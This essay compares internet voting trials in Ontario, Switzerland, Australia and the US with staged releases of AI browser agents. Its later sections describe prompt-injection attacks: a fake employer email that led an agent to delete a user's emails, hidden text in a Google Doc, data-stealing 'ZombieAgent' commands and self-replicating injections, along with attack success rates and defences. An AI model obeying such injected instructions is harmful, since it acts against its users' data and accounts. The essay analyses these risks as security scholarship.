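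The clerk's savings are easier to estimate. Marshall estimated staffing costs of $29,700 for a paper election in Springwater and $10,000 for an electronic one. The difference is about a dollar for each of Springwater's roughly 19,000 eligible voters, before the vendor's fee. That is a small amount, but these towns also have small election budgets. Goodman and Stokes report that some of the smaller municipalities could afford either paper or internet voting but not both, and most of them chose internet voting because it was cheaper, easier for voters and faster to count.

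Supply problems have added to the pressure to adopt online voting. In 2025 the clerk of Essex, near Windsor, warned his council of "some issues with tabulators", the machines that count paper ballots, and proposed electronic voting instead. Councillors voted 5–2 to keep paper (Sarnia News Today, *Essex to stick with paper ballots for the 2026 municipal election*, 2025). Halton Hills had to replace its supplier, Dominion, which no longer offers online voting (Milton Reporter, *Halton Hills spends $200K to manage 2026 election*). The town looked for one company to provide both its tabulators and its voting portal. One councillor objected that the town was committing itself to online voting without knowing who would provide it or how it would work.

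Vendors also limit how many municipalities or voters they will serve in an election, so Marshall urged her council to decide in September 2025, nearly eight months before the legal deadline. Such limits make councils commit early, when they know least about the product. Guelph's council also wanted to explore internet voting for 2026, but the bidders did not meet the city's minimum technical score, according to the City of Guelph (2025).

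A shortage of machines alone doesn't justify giving up paper ballots. Fewer than 6,000 people voted in Springwater in 2022, and a township of that size could share machines with its neighbours or count by hand. A town that wants convenience can also keep paper. According to the Association of Municipalities of Ontario's *2026 Vote Methods by Municipality*, Cornwall added internet voting for 2026 and kept its paper ballots, while Belleville brought paper back after an election without it.

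### Does internet voting bring in new voters?

Supporters of internet voting have long argued that an easier way to vote would raise turnout. A town's turnout record rarely shows whether it did, and both supporters and opponents could cite Springwater's. Turnout there was 30% in 2006 and 38% in 2010, when everyone voted on paper. It rose to 42% in 2014, when voters could choose between paper, internet and telephone, then fell to 38% in 2018, when they had the same choices, and to 33% in 2022, when the township dropped paper.

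Results elsewhere are just as mixed. A news report reproduced in Corp Comm Connects (2022) found that turnout had drifted upwards in Markham after it adopted online voting but had fallen from 48% to 40% in Peterborough, while four other municipalities had seen only declines. A simple comparison between municipalities would make internet voting look better than it is, because small municipalities are the most likely to have dropped paper and also had higher turnout in October 2026. Turnout was about 42% in Ontario municipalities with fewer than 10,000 people and 36% in the province as a whole, according to Napanee Today's *Ontario Municipal Elections* (2026).

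The race itself can affect turnout more than the voting method does. Turnout reached 46% in Toronto, where people could vote in person, by post or by proxy. In CP24's *Why Toronto's municipal election turnout beat the provincial average* (2026), a political scientist attributes this mainly to a close contest for mayor.

Goodman and Stokes tried to separate the effect of internet voting from such influences. They collected turnout in five elections between 2000 and 2014 for the 98 Ontario municipalities that had used internet voting. The municipalities adopted it in different years. The model compares each municipality with itself over time and removes changes common to all of them in a given election. Because 97 of the 98 used internet voting in 2014, that election has almost no comparison group.

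Switzerland offered a cleaner comparison. Federal law capped the share of a canton's residents who could vote online in national referendums, so Geneva and Zurich offered it in only some municipalities. All the municipalities voted on the same questions on the same day. In *Internet Voting and Turnout*, Germann and Serdült compared the change in turnout in municipalities with and without internet voting. For example, if turnout rose from 50% to 54% in those with it and from 49% to 53% in the others, the estimated effect would be zero. They had data for 45 municipalities in Geneva, 20 of which offered internet voting, and 171 in Zurich, 13 of which did.

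The table gives the results in percentage points. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Study and model | Estimated effect on turnout | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman and Stokes, Ontario, main estimate | +3.5 | +0.4 to +6.6 |
| Goodman and Stokes, allowing for postal voting and the removal of paper | +7.2 | +3.7 to +10.7 |
| Germann and Serdült, Geneva | 0.0 | −0.6 to +0.5 |
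| Germann and Serdült, Zurich | −0.6 | −1.7 to +0.5 |

In Ontario, where 43% of eligible people voted, a rise of 3.5 points means about 8% more voters. That could decide some races, since 12% of competitive mayoral races in the data were decided by less than 3.5 points. The estimate is somewhat fragile. When Goodman and Stokes left out seven municipalities with incomplete records, it fell to 3.1 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the confidence interval just included zero. For comparison, they estimated that turnout is 12.4 points higher in a mayoral race decided by a single vote than in an uncontested one.

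Postal voting can explain why the Ontario and Swiss results differ. Every Swiss voter already received a postal ballot automatically, so voting online only saved a trip to the mailbox. In Geneva, about 80% of votes came by post even where people could vote online. In Ontario, where some municipalities had already introduced postal voting, the estimated effect of online voting on turnout doubles once the model accounts for it. The estimated effect of postal voting was larger, at 9.5 points, though Goodman and Stokes warn against relying on that number because they lacked earlier data for many of the places that adopted postal voting. A council that wants higher turnout might gain as much from mailing paper ballots as from offering online voting.

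Norway's internet voting trial shifted voters online without raising turnout. About 70,000 people voted online in 2013, or 36.3% of voters in the trial municipalities, according to the Norwegian government's *Internet voting trials*, but turnout there changed much as it did in the rest of the country. Norway's Institute for Social Research (ISF) also followed people who had not voted in 2011. In 2013, 30% of them voted on paper and 19% online. About 39% of these returning voters therefore used the internet, close to the share among all voters, which gives little sign that online voting brought them back.

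Estonian findings support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *The impact of remote Internet voting on reducing the cost* (2026) used six post-election surveys and found that voters became more likely to vote online than on paper when a round trip to the polling station took more than about 30 minutes. Distance had much less effect on whether people voted at all, and the study concludes that internet voting has little capacity to raise overall turnout. Respondents estimated their own travel times, and those who didn't vote may exaggerate them as an excuse.

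People abroad are the exception, since internet voting seems to raise their turnout. When a federal intervention suspended internet voting in four of eight Swiss cantons, registered voters abroad from those four had to vote by post. In *Internet voting increases expatriate voter turnout*, Germann (2021) found that their turnout fell by 4.1 to 6.4 percentage points relative to the cantons that kept internet voting. In Norway, turnout among citizens abroad was nine percentage points higher for those who could vote online, but only they had also received a polling card by post, so the reminder may explain some of the difference.

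For most people, internet voting mainly replaces another way of voting. It raises turnout modestly where no other remote method exists, and most reliably among voters for whom the alternative is slow or difficult. The four US agencies made an exception for this small group in their advice against electronic return. Offering internet voting to the general public exposes far more votes to attack and brings in fewer new voters for each vote exposed. Ontario's municipalities seem to have reached a similar view of turnout. In *Turn Up the Turnout* (2025), AMO accepts that making voting more convenient has not stopped the decline and wants to concentrate on motivating people to vote.

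### Who gains and who bears the loss

One explanation for the spread of both technologies is that adopters benefit at once, while the losses are delayed, uncertain or fall on others. This is largely right for internet voting. A clerk saves on staff and has results the same evening, and a voter saves a trip. If someone alters the votes, the defeated candidate and her supporters bear the loss, and they may never find out.

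Clerks do suffer from failures that people can see. Huntsville, Ontario, used internet voting in 2010 and then dropped it because an overloaded server had stopped some people from voting. A clerk therefore has good reason to demand a portal that stays up, but much less reason to demand one whose count can be verified. Councillors' incentives are mixed. Goodman and Stokes note that some fear new voters might unseat them, but found that the main reasons for refusing internet voting were security, cost and the integrity of elections, so some councils clearly do consider losses that would fall on other people.

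The same three demands exist for AI agents, but OpenAI's suggestions for its Dots agents, such as watching for an apartment, are mostly about convenience. Agents may have a better case on convenience than internet voting does. Few people would check apartment listings every hour for weeks, so an agent that does it provides something new instead of just saving them an errand. Agents may also give independence to users who can't operate a mouse or read a badly designed website, and may save firms money on staff. Many of these benefits require less access than a general agent has. For example, an agent that watches listings doesn't need the user's mailbox or bank card.

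The user of an AI agent also bears many of the losses herself, which gives her a reason to be careful. In the attack OpenAI described in 2025, the agent sent a resignation letter in the user's name. If an agent buys the wrong thing, she can see the charge on her card statement and cancel her subscription to the agent.

Even so, careful people may stop reading approval requests, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one request in 10,000 hides an attack that would cost the user $1,000. Reading a request properly then saves her ten cents on average. If it takes 20 seconds and she values her time at $30 an hour, reading costs her about 17 cents, so she can reasonably click "approve" without reading. Now suppose each successful attack also costs other people $1,000, because the agent leaks their messages or passes the attack on to their agents. The expected loss is now 20 cents,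 so she ought to read the request, but half of the benefit would go to people she may never meet. If the loss or the rate of attack were high enough, reading would be worth her time for her own sake, which is why a request to transfer her savings deserves more attention than a request to open a web page.

Inside a firm, the incentives are closer to those in voting. An employee who connects an agent to the company's files finishes her work sooner, but a leak would harm the company and its customers. She may never learn of the leak, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

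Companies that make agents also have a reason to release them early, even if they would all prefer more time. A company that waits until its agent resists every prompt injection loses subscribers to rivals whose agents have the same weakness. But an agent's maker has more to fear from a successful attack than the vendor of a voting portal does. A customer whose agent has emptied her account can show her bank statement and the company's records to a journalist or a court, while a voter whose vote was changed has no such proof.

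## What internet voting trials showed and what they could not show

A pilot is a limited live use of a system, run to inform a decision about wider use. Many places introduced internet voting through pilots, which answered some practical questions well. Norway's trial moved voters online without raising turnout. In Basel-Stadt, about 10,300 citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could vote online in March 2026, and roughly one in five did, casting 2,048 votes. The Swiss trials have also shown that internet voting only partly solves the problem of slow mail, because voters abroad still get their authorisation codes by post, often far too late (Swissinfo, *E-voting debacle in Basel*, 2026).

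A pilot tests security only if someone attacks it. A hostile government would gain little by changing the result of a small trial, and it would risk revealing a method it could save for a bigger election. A small pilot would therefore probably run without incident whether or not the system was secure. To learn about security, officials have to invite capable attackers and have a way to detect successful attacks.

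### Flaws that outsiders found

Washington, D.C., built a website where overseas voters could upload marked ballots, and planned to use it in the November 2010 election. That autumn, the city first held a mock election and invited anyone to try to break in. Within 48 hours, a University of Michigan team led by Alex Halderman, who later led the analysis of Estonia's system, had almost complete control of the server.

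The site put part of each uploaded file's name into the command that encrypted the ballot. The team found that a file name with the right punctuation would run as a command, the same kind of flaw that allows SQL injection. They changed every vote in the mock election and could see how nearly everyone had voted. They also found a file of letters containing login details for 937 real voters.

Election officials took nearly two business days to notice the attack, even though the team had set the page thanking voters to play Michigan's fight song. No real votes were affected. The city dropped online ballot return for the November election and let overseas voters download blank ballots instead. The slow detection was more worrying than the programming mistake, which was easy to fix, because an intruder who left no obvious sign could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

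The next attack, on a system called iVote, was uninvited. More than 280,000 people, about 5% of voters, used iVote in the March 2015 state election in New South Wales, Australia. The state's electoral commission had ordered several security studies beforehand, and officials had told the public that a vote couldn't be tampered with. Halderman and Teague (2015), in *The New South Wales iVote System*, describe what they found when they examined the public parts of the system during voting.

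The main server was well configured, but the voting page also loaded a tool for analysing web traffic from another company's server. That server still accepted a weak form of encryption, a leftover from American export rules of the 1990s. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as an insecure wifi network, could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker forces the voter's browser and the outside server to use the weak encryption.
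2. He breaks the server's temporary key, which took about seven hours and cost about $100 in rented computing.
3. He replaces the analysis tool with his own code. The browser shows no warning.
4. His code runs inside the voting page, changes the vote before the page encrypts it, and sends him a copy of what the voter had chosen.

Halderman and Vanessa Teague demonstrated this on the commission's practice site. Voters could phone a service that read their votes back to them, but they got the instructions from the same web page they voted on. An attacker who controlled the page could show them a false phone number, where a machine would read back the vote they had meant to cast.

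The two researchers reported the flaw to Australia's computer emergency team on a Friday afternoon, and the commission removed the tool around midday on Saturday. By then voting had been open for five days and about 66,000 people had voted. The last seat in the state's upper house was decided by 3,177 votes. Moving about 1,600 votes directly from one contender to the other would have closed that gap, and that is 2.4% of the votes cast while the system was exposed. Nobody knows whether an attacker did this, and the result was left unchanged.

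In 2018 West Virginia let some voters abroad use a phone app called Voatz without first holding a public test like Washington's. That November 144 people voted with it, and state officials called the trial a success. Denver, a county in Utah and two in Oregon then tried the app with small groups of voters. In February 2020, almost two years after the first votes, Michael Specter, James Koppel and Daniel Weitzner of MIT published an analysis of the app. They had no access to the company's servers, so they reverse-engineered the Android app and built a stand-in server from what they learned. They found that someone who controlled a voter's phone could read or change the vote, and someone who could only watch the network traffic might work out the choice from the size of the encrypted message.

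Voatz objected that the researchers had studied an old version and had never connected to the real system. A month later, security auditors paid by Voatz and Bradley Tusk's philanthropy confirmed the findings and added many of their own. West Virginia had already moved to another supplier. No evidence emerged that anyone had altered a vote, but with 144 voters, attackers had little reason to try.

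Voatz continued to work in public elections after these findings. It entered the Ontario market in 2022, with 14 municipalities and about 402,000 eligible voters, according to a census of suppliers by Klassen and colleagues. The company may have fixed the problems the auditors found. But the West Virginia trial was far smaller, with 144 voters, and an Ontario council could not have learned from that uneventful vote whether the app would withstand a serious attack.

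In February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of a new voting system made by Scytl. Around the same time it invited hackers to attack the system, and about 3,200 people registered. None of them broke into the electronic ballot box. But Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Teague read the code and found a flaw in the system's most important safeguard.

That safeguard was the mathematical evidence that the server had shuffled the encrypted votes without changing any. Such evidence is convincing only if whoever controls the server doesn't know a certain relation between some of the numbers used to produce it. But the code let the server choose those numbers, so somebody in control of it could pick numbers whose relation they knew, replace votes, and produce evidence that passed every check. Swiss Post said that the error had been discovered in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected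 it.

The new system had not yet counted any real votes, but later that March researchers found another error, which also affected the version four cantons were already using. Swiss Post said it had no sign of manipulation and suspended the system before the next national vote. In New South Wales, where a state election was in progress, the electoral commission found that iVote also contained the faulty shuffle. The commission judged the danger small because the affected computer was offline, and kept using the system.

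The two Swiss results are compatible because the invited hackers were mostly trying to get in from outside, while the faulty shuffle would have helped someone who already controlled the server. A public attack tests a system only against the attacks that its rules and timetable allow. If Swiss Post had held the attack but kept the code secret, it would have had a good result for a system whose proofs an insider could forge.

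Scytl's next known fault was much simpler. When Ontario's voting sites started to go live in late September 2022, Klassen and colleagues examined the six suppliers' login pages and found that Scytl's server lacked a standard setting that stops other websites from displaying a page inside their own. An attacker on the voter's network could therefore redirect her to a false site that showed the genuine ballot under a thin layer with the candidates' names swapped. A voter who thought she was clicking on Smith would select Jones. The vote would come from her own device and internet address, so nothing about it would look odd at the server's end.

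The false site could pass as genuine partly because 87% of the municipalities that voted only online had a new web address that year, which voters had never seen. The researchers met Scytl on 14 October, during the voting period. The company changed the setting the next day and warned its municipal clients, improving protection for more than a million eligible voters. The researchers noticed the same gap at Neuvote, a smaller supplier, too late for it to act before the election. They don't report any attack on real votes. They think an ordinary penetration test, in which a client pays specialists to attack its system, would probably have caught the missing setting, but suppliers and towns rarely publish such tests, so outsiders can't tell whether one took place.

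### Breakdowns during elections

When a voting site stops working, voters complain at once. In December 2021, the iVote system couldn't cope with demand during New South Wales's local council elections. Some people who applied on the last day to vote online never received the details they needed to log in.

The electoral commission knew who had applied and how many of them had been shut out in each council area, so it could estimate whether their votes might have changed who won the last seat. It concluded that they might have in Kempsey, Singleton and one ward of Shellharbour, although only a few dozen people had been shut out in each. The commission asked the state's Supreme Court to rule on those results. The court declared them void in March 2022, and voters there went back to the polls.

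In 2015, by contrast, nobody had to vote again, although 66,000 votes had passed through a system in which an outsider could have changed them, and the margin was 3,177. The outcomes differed because missing votes can be traced to named voters, so a court can count them and compare the total with the margin. Nobody could tell a court how many votes had been altered in 2015, or show that any had been.

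Suppliers also lose clients after outages. On election night in Ontario in 2018, Dominion had too little bandwidth, and voters in some municipalities couldn't get through. By 2022, 34 of its 49 municipal clients had moved to another supplier and eight had given up online voting. Klassen and colleagues suspect the outage was a large part of the reason. Voatz, however, gained its 14 Ontario clients two years after researchers had shown how to change votes cast through its system. The councils' other reasons are unknown, but the pattern fits a market in which clients judge a supplier mainly by the failures they can see.

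The failure in Basel-Stadt was visible too, though its cause is harder to establish. On 5 March 2026, three days before a federal vote, staff found during a preparatory step that they could not use the keys to the electronic ballot box, which were stored on USB sticks. A government spokesman told Swissinfo that staff had tried three sticks, "all with the correct code", and that none had worked, although they had done the procedure countless times. Computer specialists couldn't recover the contents, and nobody counted the 2,048 votes.

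Voters who heard about the problem before polling day couldn't replace their votes. Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* describes a former Basel politician, living just over the French border, who stood outside the city hall with a sign saying that her vote didn't count. The missing votes made no difference to the federal vote only because its results happened to be clear enough. A Green member of parliament said that if any of the four questions had been very close, the country would have had to vote on it again.

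The canton suspended its trial until the end of 2026. It had planned to extend the trial that year to voters living in Switzerland. It also ordered an outside investigation, and the public prosecutor opened a criminal inquiry. Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reports that the canton had said in its first announcement that nothing pointed to manipulation by third parties. The prosecutor's digital crime specialists later found signs that raised "an initial suspicion of electoral fraud", which is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that anyone committed fraud.

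More than a month after the vote, with the cause still unexplained, a security researcher published a theory in *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (Reversemode). He leads the rankings in Swiss Post's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. From the published code, he infers that the sticks held passwords belonging to members of the canton's electoral board. The software turns those passwords into the secret key and then erases them from its memory. They are at least 24 characters long, so nobody could guess them. He thinks it likely that someone with access to the sticks deliberately entered wrong PINs until the sticks wiped themselves, as secure sticks of this type usually do.

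His argument assumes that three sticks wouldn't fail together by chance. If each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail about one time in a billion. But the failures may not have been independent. The sticks could have come from one faulty batch, or staff could have made the same mistake preparing all three. He also assumes that Basel used the kind of stick Swiss Post recommends. Sabotage is possible, but so is an ordinary explanation that nobody has found yet.

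The canton and the Swiss Federal Chancellery stressed that the sticks belonged to the canton and that Swiss Post's system had worked. Michael Hermann, a political scientist interviewed by Swissinfo, answered that human error is also part of the system. From a voter's point of view, Hermann has the stronger argument, because every vote has to pass through both Swiss Post's software and the canton's. The design also has to balance secrecy against the risk of loss. Secrecy requires that no single official can open the ballot box early, and keeping fewer copies of the passwords protects the votes from curious staff but makes it easier to lose everything.

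### Votes cast with other people's letters

Some fraud would leave nothing to investigate. In Ontario, someone who takes a voter's unopened PIN letter from a recycling bin and works out the voter's date of birth can vote in her name. The system records a valid login and a valid ballot. If the town has no paper voting and the voter didn't intend to vote, she won't try to, so she won't discover that someone already has.

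Where a town asks for the full date of birth, an attacker would face about 25,000 plausible combinations of day, month and year, far too many to try on a login page. Where a town asks only for the year, Klassen and colleagues estimate that about 64 guesses would be enough on average, or fewer if the voter's first name was popular for only a few years. The attacker could also guess outside the voting site, on three public websites that let people confirm their registration by entering a name, address and date of birth. The letter already gives the name and address. The researchers also downloaded an old leak of Facebook data and found full dates of birth for 22,308 Ontario residents.

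To estimate how many elections this could affect, they compared the margin in each 2022 race with the number of letters an attacker would need. They set the limit at 1,000 letters, by analogy with a campaign that knocks on a thousand doors. The margin was ten votes or fewer in 24 races, 11 to 100 in 148, and 101 to 1,000 in 528. These 700 races were in about 70% of the municipalities without paper ballots.

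The study also gave each of the 219 municipalities with online voting a risk score. Municipalities got points for a small electorate, low turnout, the lack of any other way to vote, close races, and a weak second credential. Sioux Lookout, in northern Ontario, scored highest, at 40 points. It had 3,185 eligible voters, 33% turnout, no paper ballots, and six council races decided by 1,000 votes or fewer. In total, 153 municipalities (70%) scored 20 points or more, which the study classes as high or extreme risk.

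That figure doesn't mean that fraud was likely in 70% of municipalities. The researchers chose the weights and the threshold by judgement. Because the points for close races add up, a council with many seats tends to score higher than one with few. The researchers didn't count discarded letters, since collecting them would have raised legal problems. Their evidence that people throw letters away unopened comes from one official's report about one place.

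The study shows how hard it would be to make usable letters scarce. If people had securely destroyed half of all unused letters, 86 municipalities would still have had more usable letters left over than votes cast. If people had destroyed only one in five, 184 municipalities would have. None of the sample letters the researchers found online told recipients to destroy an unused letter, and anyone who never opened the envelope wouldn't have seen such an instruction.

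Ontario voted again in October 2026 using the same basic method. People in North Bay had received voter cards for strangers and dead people, and this became known because recipients reported it. A recipient who said nothing and used a dead person's card would have needed that person's date of birth, which obituaries often give, and no living voter would have been able to object.

Burlington emails voters a second code, so a voting letter taken from a recycling bin isn't enough to vote. Klassen and colleagues recommend this kind of safeguard. For towns that don't collect email addresses, they suggest an even simpler measure. After the election, the town would mail a thank-you letter to everyone recorded as having voted and ask anyone who received one without voting to call the clerk. The letters wouldn't prevent fraud, but they would give the town its first estimate of how much there is.

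### What a clean record is worth

No one has proved that an attacker changed a real vote in any of these public elections. Defenders of internet voting can reasonably treat this as some evidence in its favour, because if hackers were altering online votes crudely and often, at least one case would probably have been discovered in twenty years. Perhaps few people want to alter votes, since spreading false rumours about an election takes fewer resources and carries less risk.

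As with Estonia's record, how much weight depends on the chance that someone would have noticed. Suppose that before an election an official puts the chance of successful fraud at *p*, and that the official's safeguards would reveal such fraud with probability *d*. If the election passes and nothing comes to light, the chance that fraud took place anyway is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Take *p* as 10%. With safeguards that would reveal nine frauds in ten, the chance falls to about 1%. With safeguards that would reveal one in twenty, it falls only to about 9.5%, and the official has learned almost nothing. (The 10% is an invented figure, and nobody has a good basis for a real one.)

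The value of *d* varies by attack, even within one system. It is high for an attack that stops people from voting, as in New South Wales in 2021, and close to zero for votes cast with discarded letters in a town without paper ballots. If an official says that a system has run for five elections without a known attack, that may be good evidence about the first danger, but it is no evidence about the second.

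Another limit is that a reviewer can test a system against every published attack and still miss one that other people already know about. In the 2015 iVote election, the outside server had a second weakness besides the one that Halderman and Teague reported, and it put users of every popular browser at risk. Halderman and Teague knew about it because one of them belonged to the team that had discovered it, but they couldn't say so because browser makers were still preparing a fix. The team made it public on 20 May, nearly two months after the election. Since these researchers had found the weakness before it was public, a hostile agency could have found it too.

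A pilot with no reported incidents is also weak evidence that a larger election would be secure, because the attackers' motives change. Hardly anyone had reason to attack West Virginia's 144 votes, so an attack was unlikely whatever the quality of the app. Once hundreds of thousands of people can vote online, a successful attack is worth much more. This is a reason to distrust a plan that extends a system to everybody because no incidents were reported in a small pilot.

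None of this shows that fraud happened. A critic who treats the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful attackers makes the opposite error, because under the formula, finding no evidence never raises the chance of fraud above the official's starting figure.

### Are fixed faults a good sign?

Defenders argue, more persuasively than when they cite the clean record, that all complex software has faults and that trials exist to find them. After the failure in Basel-Stadt, the Federal Chancellery told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that such an incident "does not call the trial operation into question" and instead shows why a trial is needed.

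Switzerland has the strongest claim to this defence. After the collapse of 2019, the government redesigned its trials around "fully verifiable" systems. The Federal Chancellery says the redesign aims to develop the systems further, control and monitor them effectively, increase transparency and trust, and work more closely with scientists. Swiss Post publishes its code and pays people who find faults in it. Reversemode describes a 2022 finding that a malicious USB stick could run an attacker's program on the system's computers, and reports that this attack is no longer possible.

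In July 2026, Swiss Post again let the public attack its e-voting system. Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026) reports that more than twice as many people took part as the year before and that none of them broke into the ballot box. Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026) counts six bugs, none critical, for which Swiss Post paid 38,000 francs in total. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) says that one was a high-risk issue. The software has probably improved, since more people searched and still found nothing critical. Such a test is much better evidence of security than an election that nobody is known to have attacked.

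The test is evidence only about the software. The hackers attacked a copy of Swiss Post's system, while the failure four months earlier had involved a canton's own USB sticks. A prize fund of this size also might not persuade a foreign intelligence service to report a serious flaw, since it might prefer to keep the flaw for later use.

The other cases support the defence less well. In a working process, people whose job is to look for faults find them before voting starts. Washington's trial met that standard. The discovery of the iVote flaw in 2015 did not, because two academics found it on their own initiative while people were voting, after reviews ordered by the commission had missed it. The discovery of Scytl's missing setting in Ontario did not meet the standard either. Voatz's flaws went unpublished through almost two years of public elections. The electoral commission and Scytl can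 fairly take credit for repairing iVote and the Ontario portal quickly once someone had reported the faults. But a process that depends on volunteers gives no assurance about faults that they lacked the time, access or luck to find.

Scytl supplied iVote in 2015, the Swiss system in 2019 and the system for a quarter of Ontario's eligible online voters in 2022. Outsiders found a serious fault each time. The faults were different, but experience with the first two had not produced a routine that caught the third, which was among the easiest to avoid.

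The Chancellery's argument also needs a limit, because no result would count against continuing if a trial without incidents shows that internet voting works and a trial with a serious incident shows that trials are necessary. Officials can set one by deciding in advance which results would end the trial. The four Swiss aims include no such condition, although Swiss authorities have been willing to stop, nationally in 2019 and in Basel-Stadt in 2026. There is less evidence from Ontario, where towns and suppliers rarely publish their security tests and the national standard that recommends letting outsiders freely attack a voting service is voluntary.

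## AI agents released while prompt injection remains open

Companies often release AI agents first as a "research preview", a beta or a product for a small group of subscribers. Some of these releases resemble the pilots that towns and cantons ran for internet voting. A limited release is a pilot only if it informs a decision about wider use, so it matters what the company wanted to learn and which result would have made it delay the wider release.

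### From 1,000 testers to every paid plan

Anthropic's browser agent comes closest to a pilot. In August 2025 the company gave 1,000 subscribers an extension, then called Claude for Chrome, that let its model Claude read pages, click and fill in forms in their browsers. Anthropic admitted in its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, that it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. Its staff had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with the agent set to act without asking permission. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a notice from the user's employer called for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking first.

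Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks to 11.2%. The company also blocked the agent from financial sites and looked for testers whose work wasn't sensitive. Willison (2025), the programmer who named the "lethal trifecta", called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without fully reliable protection. But Anthropic didn't recommend the setting it had tested, and by default the agent asked the user before making purchases or taking other risky actions.

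Before widening access, Anthropic wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero". It didn't say how close.

| Step | Who could use the agent | Test | Attacks that succeeded with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot | 1,000 subscribers | 123 prepared cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025, beta | All subscribers to the Max plan | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) |
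| 2026, general release | Every paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Fable 5) |

In November Anthropic wrote that its progress had informed the decision to expand, and that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". It had also tested the pilot's original safeguards with an older model, Sonnet 4, against the automated attacker, which succeeded 10.7% of the time. The improvement was therefore not just a result of switching tests.

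According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the general release now lets the agent act without asking when it judges an action safe, unless the user turns this off. Programs called probes look for likely attacks in the pages and emails it reads, and another program blocks any action that doesn't match the user's request. By the time of the release, no attack in the original test succeeded against the newest models even with these safeguards off, so Anthropic replaced the test with a harder one.

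Anthropic also ran the harder test on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards it had in November 2025. The attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, about 12 times the 1.4% it had measured when it opened the beta. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic had changed its grading and now let the model reason before acting, but most of the difference probably comes from better attacks. Next year's attacks could likewise raise the rate for Opus 5, which was measured at zero. An Anthropic help page reports a rate under 0.08% for Opus 4.8, from a test that combines known techniques. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 16.7% figure, since it makes the decision to open the beta look worse.

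The release resembled a pilot in some ways: it started small, it had a stated purpose, and each expansion followed measured progress. But "much closer to zero" is so vague that almost any large improvement would have met that standard. The published evidence came from laboratory tests, which don't require a thousand live users. Anthropic says that some of the attacks it trains on come from monitoring real use, but neither announcement of wider access reports how many attacks users encountered or whether any worked. As in West Virginia's trial with 144 voters, the group was so small that few attackers had reason to target it.

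### Safeguards that came after the release

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser to the general public in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post contained little about prompt injection and mostly referred readers to a document about an agent from July. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, gave a long explanation the day after the launch. The protections he described included a "logged out mode", which gives the agent no access to the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user paying attention on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025).

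Soon after OpenAI launched Atlas, researchers showed that a few hidden words in a Google Doc could change what its agent did, according to Fortune (2025). Two months after the launch, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection would probably never go away entirely, and gave Atlas users a model trained against attacks the company had found itself. OpenAI says it had been strengthening its defences since long before the launch, and finding an attack in-house is better than learning of it from a victim. But OpenAI gave the public a fuller account of the product's weaknesses only after releasing it.

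In the same month, OpenAI moved the feature that connects ChatGPT to a user's email and file storage out of beta. It also fixed a flaw in that feature, which the security company Radware had found and called ZombieAgent. Attackers could use hidden commands to steal data, keep the attack active in later sessions and spread it to other people, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

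OpenAI added other safeguards in 2026. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes one, called Safe Url, that is meant to stop agents from leaking private data through the web addresses they open. Safe Url looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to an outsider, then either shows the user what the agent would send and asks her to confirm, or blocks the transfer. This helps even when the attacker has already fooled the model.

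The strongest protection OpenAI sells is Lockdown Mode, which it offered to large organisations in February 2026 and to individuals in June. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection*, describes it as a feature for the small number of users who might need it. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI rolls out Lockdown Mode to more ChatGPT users* lists live web browsing, deep research, file downloads and agent mode among the features it disables. A journalist with confidential sources may welcome that trade-off. But OpenAI wouldn't need to make her choose if it had a design that kept private data safe while the agent browsed freely, and calling a system unsecurable means that it lacks such a design.

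Other features carry an "Elevated risk" label. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, these features are optional, in early access and outside the company's standard warranties, and prompt injection is the most common reason for the label. OpenAI may remove a label once it decides that the risks are "reasonably mitigated", but it gives no figure for that either.

### How OpenAI approved Dots

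On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed self-copying prompt injections that it had found in simulations. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company responded by training future models against them. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI launched Dots.

OpenAI published its safety tests of Dots on the day of release. That was an improvement on its handling of GPT-5.6, when, according to TechRepublic, it added the prompt-injection results to the model's documentation in August, after the release. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace for each agent, secure sign-ins, user-set rules, and a separate check before the agent acts.

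Human testers found weaknesses in Dots by posing as colleagues, online shops and other agents. Dots resisted malicious attachments and hidden text, and every attempt to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address failed. The weaknesses concerned when an agent should disclose sensitive information and when it should ask the user first. OpenAI tightened its confirmation rules, and these worked in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

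OpenAI judged that "deployment is appropriate" because the remaining vulnerabilities were so hard to exploit. An internal safety group made a recommendation based on a longer report that OpenAI keeps private, and the company's leaders made the decision.

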